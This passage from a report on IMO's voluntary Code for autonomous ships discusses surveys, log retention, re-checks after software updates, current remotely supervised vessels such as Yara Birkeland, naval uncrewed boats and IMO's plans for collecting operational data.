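The ship and the centre each have an initial survey, annual and intermediate surveys, and a renewal survey. Certificates on the usual cycle for cargo ships last up to five years. A certificate lapses if the owner misses a survey, if nobody endorses it when required, or if the ship moves to another state's flag.

IMO includes "inspection of operational records" in the ship's annual and intermediate surveys, as appropriate. This could be a good check on supervision, but logs need only be kept for 30 days. If the owner of the example ship deletes everything after that, the surveyor can inspect about one month of records in twelve. Operators and managers also know when the survey is due.

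The owner could keep the monthly indicators for the full life of the certificate and save the complete data for every late response, override and fallback. A random sample of uneventful hours would also be worth keeping, because otherwise the surveyor sees only the encounters that the owner's software flagged as important.

The corresponding provision for the centre covers inspection, verification and testing but doesn't mention operational records. The omission is odd because the centre is where people acknowledge alerts and give orders. A surveyor can still ask for the centre's records, and the flag administration would do well to instruct surveyors to always do so.

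Problems at a centre can affect ships under several flags. When a centre's certificate for one ship lapses or an administration withdraws it, that administration should review the ship's own certificate and any others it has issued for the same centre. This provision doesn't cover certificates that other flag states have issued. If three ships supervised from one desk fly three different flags, two of the administrations may hear of the problem only from the owner, unless all three have agreed to inform one another.

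### When a change calls for a new check

An approval can become out of date between surveys when software, staffing or equipment changes. Under paragraph 8.2.5 in Part II of the Code, the owner should re-evaluate the concept of operations after any hardware, software, operational or management change to the ship or the centre. Paragraphs 5.2 and 5.4 are narrower, providing for additional surveys after major repairs, renewals or modifications.

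| Change to the example ship's operation | Check under the Code |
|---|---|
| New version of the collision-avoidance software | Re-evaluation; also a survey if the change is major, for example because it may affect compatibility, security or stability |
| New mode of operation in dense traffic | Revised concept of operations, a repeat of the affected part of the risk assessment, and a survey to confirm that the ship still complies |
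| Another centre added to the ship's approved list | Survey of the ship, as well as the new centre's own certification |
| Repair after a serious steering failure | Survey of the ship |
| Operators' watches lengthened from eight hours to 12 | Re-evaluation of the concept of operations |

The word "major" leaves room for dispute. A supplier might lower the confidence that the software needs before it treats an echo as a boat. This changes one number and doesn't affect the software's compatibility, security or stability, but the operator might receive 30 alerts a watch instead of ten. An operator who deals with two false alarms for every real one will soon respond differently to every alert. The owner should therefore count as major any change that alters what operators see or how often they have to act.

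A full survey after every update would be impractical if the supplier issues one every fortnight. As a first check, the owner can run 500 saved encounters through the new version before installing it. If its decision differs in 12, a master can examine those 12. The other vessels in a recording will not react to the new version's turns, so a changed decision that looks safe on replay may still need a simulator test.

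After an important update, the owner should also restart the monthly figures. Two years of good results with the old version are weak evidence of how well operators will spot the new version's mistakes.

### Ships in service in late 2026

Much of the published information about working ships comes from their owners and suppliers, who have an interest in making progress sound smooth. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland has one of the longest public histories. Its owner, Yara, says the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage under human supervision in March 2023, on an 11-nautical-mile route that takes about an hour. In 2024 a crew of three was still aboard to supervise it, which the company attributed to regulatory issues.

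Kongsberg, which supplies the ship's technology, reported around the same time that the crew had shrunk from five to three. Staff at the control centre in Horten monitored Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese, and could take over steering remotely if necessary. Kongsberg also expected full approval that year to move the chief engineer's job ashore for all three ships, after tests overseen by DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. Workboat365 reported that the first approval came later than expected, in July 2025, and covered only one ship.

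Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that by mid-2026 the three ships were sailing without a chief engineer aboard. Marit still had two people on board, who could take control while the owner waited for final approval. The project next aims to get permission to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. More than three years after Yara Birkeland's first autonomous voyage, people on the bridge are still the safeguard against a collision.

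In May, the same group of companies demonstrated in the Oslofjord how one crew ashore might manage several ships. In normal conditions the screens show only the most critical information. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and shows a full display, and if several ships need help at once, a second crew takes over some of them. The operators are therefore on standby and depend on the ship's systems to detect problems. Krogness reports that the demonstration showed that fleet management is feasible, but gives no response times and doesn't mention any test in which the software missed a problem. SINTEF, the research institute that first published the article, also coordinated the demonstration.

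Krogness also mentions Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel operated from a remote centre to map and inspect the seabed. It reportedly cuts emissions by 90% and crew requirements by 75%, but neither figure measures how well people supervise it. The vessel is well under the 500 gross tons at which the Code normally begins to apply.

The marine survey company Ocean Infinity operates several vessels at once for coastal surveillance in the Middle East. Haagensen (2026), an executive at the company, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* that a small team ashore monitors the vessels and intervenes when required. Haagensen does not say how many vessels each operator monitors or how many times the team has intervened, but acknowledges that working this way is more demanding, because nobody can quickly go and fix a fault by hand and the company has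 to plan its recovery procedures in advance.

Japan's MEGURI2040 project, which includes the container ship Genbu, aims to prepare for commercial use of autonomous ships. IMO notes that the project's second stage used four vessels and two remote operations centres. These figures do not show how many operators were on duty or what they were allowed to do.

| Vessels | Who is aboard | Who supervises | What the software decides | What the accounts disclose |
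|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese | Bridge crews, but no chief engineer | Bridge crews for navigation; one technician ashore for the machinery of all three | Yara Birkeland's whole route on at least one supervised voyage; its everyday share is not stated | Approval dates and crew numbers |
| Reach Remote 1 | Nobody | Operators ashore | Not stated | Savings in emissions and crew |
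| Ocean Infinity's surveillance vessels | Nobody on some or all of them | A small team ashore | Not stated; people intervene when required | The general method of working |
| MEGURI2040 vessels | Not stated | Two remote operations centres, in a role not stated | Not stated | Number of vessels and centres |

Of the evidence here, the Norwegian approvals come closest to official findings, but they cover an engineer's work, not collision avoidance. A few figures from each of these operators, such as late responses per 100 alerts, would be more useful to other owners than another demonstration.

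### Naval vessels

The Code excludes warships, so it does not require navies to keep these logs or carry out these surveys. On 14 October 2026 the acting secretary of the US Navy announced that the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel. According to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, the navy has not disclosed which vessel it is or what payload it carries. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, reports that the navy wants to use such craft more prominently.

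Shephard's title raises a problem that merchant rules only partly solve. If the example ship loses its centre, it goes into a fallback state or another approved centre takes over. A navy could name a second ship to take control, but that ship would need the right equipment, access codes and an up-to-date picture of the traffic. Its commander would also have to know whether the first ship had sunk or only stopped transmitting, because if it was still afloat, both ships might try to command the autonomous vessel.

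Fallback is also harder to choose in wartime. Stopping and waiting is often reasonable for a cargo ship off a quiet coast, but it could let an enemy capture a naval vessel. An armed vessel also needs a separate rule for its weapons, such as the 2012 US ban on choosing new targets after the link is lost. Such a rule does not settle who commands the vessel or how it avoids a fishing boat while the link is down.

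Distance adds to the difficulty. Shephard quotes the US chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, on the challenge of using uncrewed systems across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, a crossing that takes more than eight days at 25 knots. In *Prototype Warfare*, Richards describes seven companies' trials of medium-sized uncrewed vessels for the US Navy. The vessels have to carry up to 25 metric tons of payload for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. Richards argues that such a voyage demonstrates engineering, but that repeated work alongside other ships would start to show how commanders can use the vessels when communications degrade.

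Britain is still working on rules for regulating and classifying uncrewed surface vessels. When a Conservative MP asked what progress the government had made since July, the defence minister Luke Pollard replied that work "continues" with the Defence Maritime Regulator (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). Pollard added that the Royal Navy already operates all its autonomous vessels under Defence Maritime Regulations, the Ministry of Defence's framework for health, safety and the environment. The ministry is also consulting other departments so that military rules do not develop in isolation.

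The outcome matters for civilian ships because COLREG applies to naval vessels too. The example ship could one day meet a naval vessel in a crossing, with nobody aboard either ship. Navies can keep their accident records secret, so merchant owners may learn little from the navies' mistakes, even where both use similar software.

### The experience-building phase

For merchant ships, IMO intends to use evidence from service to turn the voluntary Code into a binding one. In May 2026 its safety committee agreed to an "experience-building phase" for this purpose. According to IMO's report of that session, the working group ran out of time before it could discuss how the phase should work, so the committee invited proposals for its next meeting. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists that meeting for 14 to 18 December 2026. So in early December, shipowners had no agreed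 reporting form or place to send one.

The working group's draft tasks for December include a framework for the phase, a reporting template with defined data fields, and specifications for a central data repository. South Korea suggested running the phase in three stages, modelled on the one IMO ran for its ballast water convention. Japan wanted a standard feedback form with three categories. One Sea, an industry association, asked for standardised data, strict deadlines and a search for what keeps owners from adopting the technology.

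Delegates disagreed about how much to ask for. Some wanted structured evidence, including on the skills that masters and remote operators need, while others worried about the burden, particularly on developing countries with small maritime administrations. One view was that the Code does not cover communications networks fully enough, and that these networks might need international oversight like that of the existing distress and safety system.

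The committee's road map covers data collection, data analysis, and drafting the binding code along with a new chapter XVI of SOLAS. It provides for four summaries of the data and a comprehensive report. The committee will assess whether the binding code is mature enough, and may then change the date it is planned to enter into force, 1 January 2032. Cyprus Mail reports that work on the binding version is due to continue in 2028. If owners start sending comparable data in 2027, the drafters may have only about a year of it by then.

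Some early evidence may already be lost. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, and an owner who keeps logs for only 30 days could have deleted everything recorded before mid-November by the time the committee meets. Administrations can prevent further losses by asking owners to keep their records until the template is ready.

By pooling their data, owners could answer questions that none of them can answer alone. If the example ship needs 20 takeovers a year and none is late, its owner can claim only about 86% reliability after one year, with 95% confidence. Ten similar ships would produce 600 takeovers in three years, and if none were late, the figure would rise to 99.5%. That figure would hold only if the ships were reasonably alike, so each report needs to include the type of encounter, the software version, the number of ships per operator and whether anyone was aboard.

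The data could also help define "ample time" more precisely. If every owner reported the time available and the time used for each takeover, IMO could see whether operators usually had minutes or seconds to spare, and in which encounters they ran out of time. A report that recorded only whether a collision occurred would be almost useless for this. Writing about naval prototypes, Richards distinguishes between testing whether a vessel meets a requirement and using experience to decide whether the requirement is right. That distinction applies here too, and the template should allow for both.

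Owners may not want to supply this data. The Code is voluntary, and a company that reports 12 late responses could look worse than a competitor that reports none because it measures only acknowledgements. Confidential reporting would encourage honesty, but it would keep the results from the fishermen and ferry passengers who share the water. A reasonable compromise would be to publish totals for each type of operation and give the ship-by-ship figures to flag administrations.

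The mix of ships is harder to correct. If most early reports come from ships like Yara Birkeland, with officers on the bridge, the data will include many encounters in which someone aboard could look out of the window. IMO would then have the least evidence about ships with nobody aboard, whose safety depends most on the supervisor ashore.
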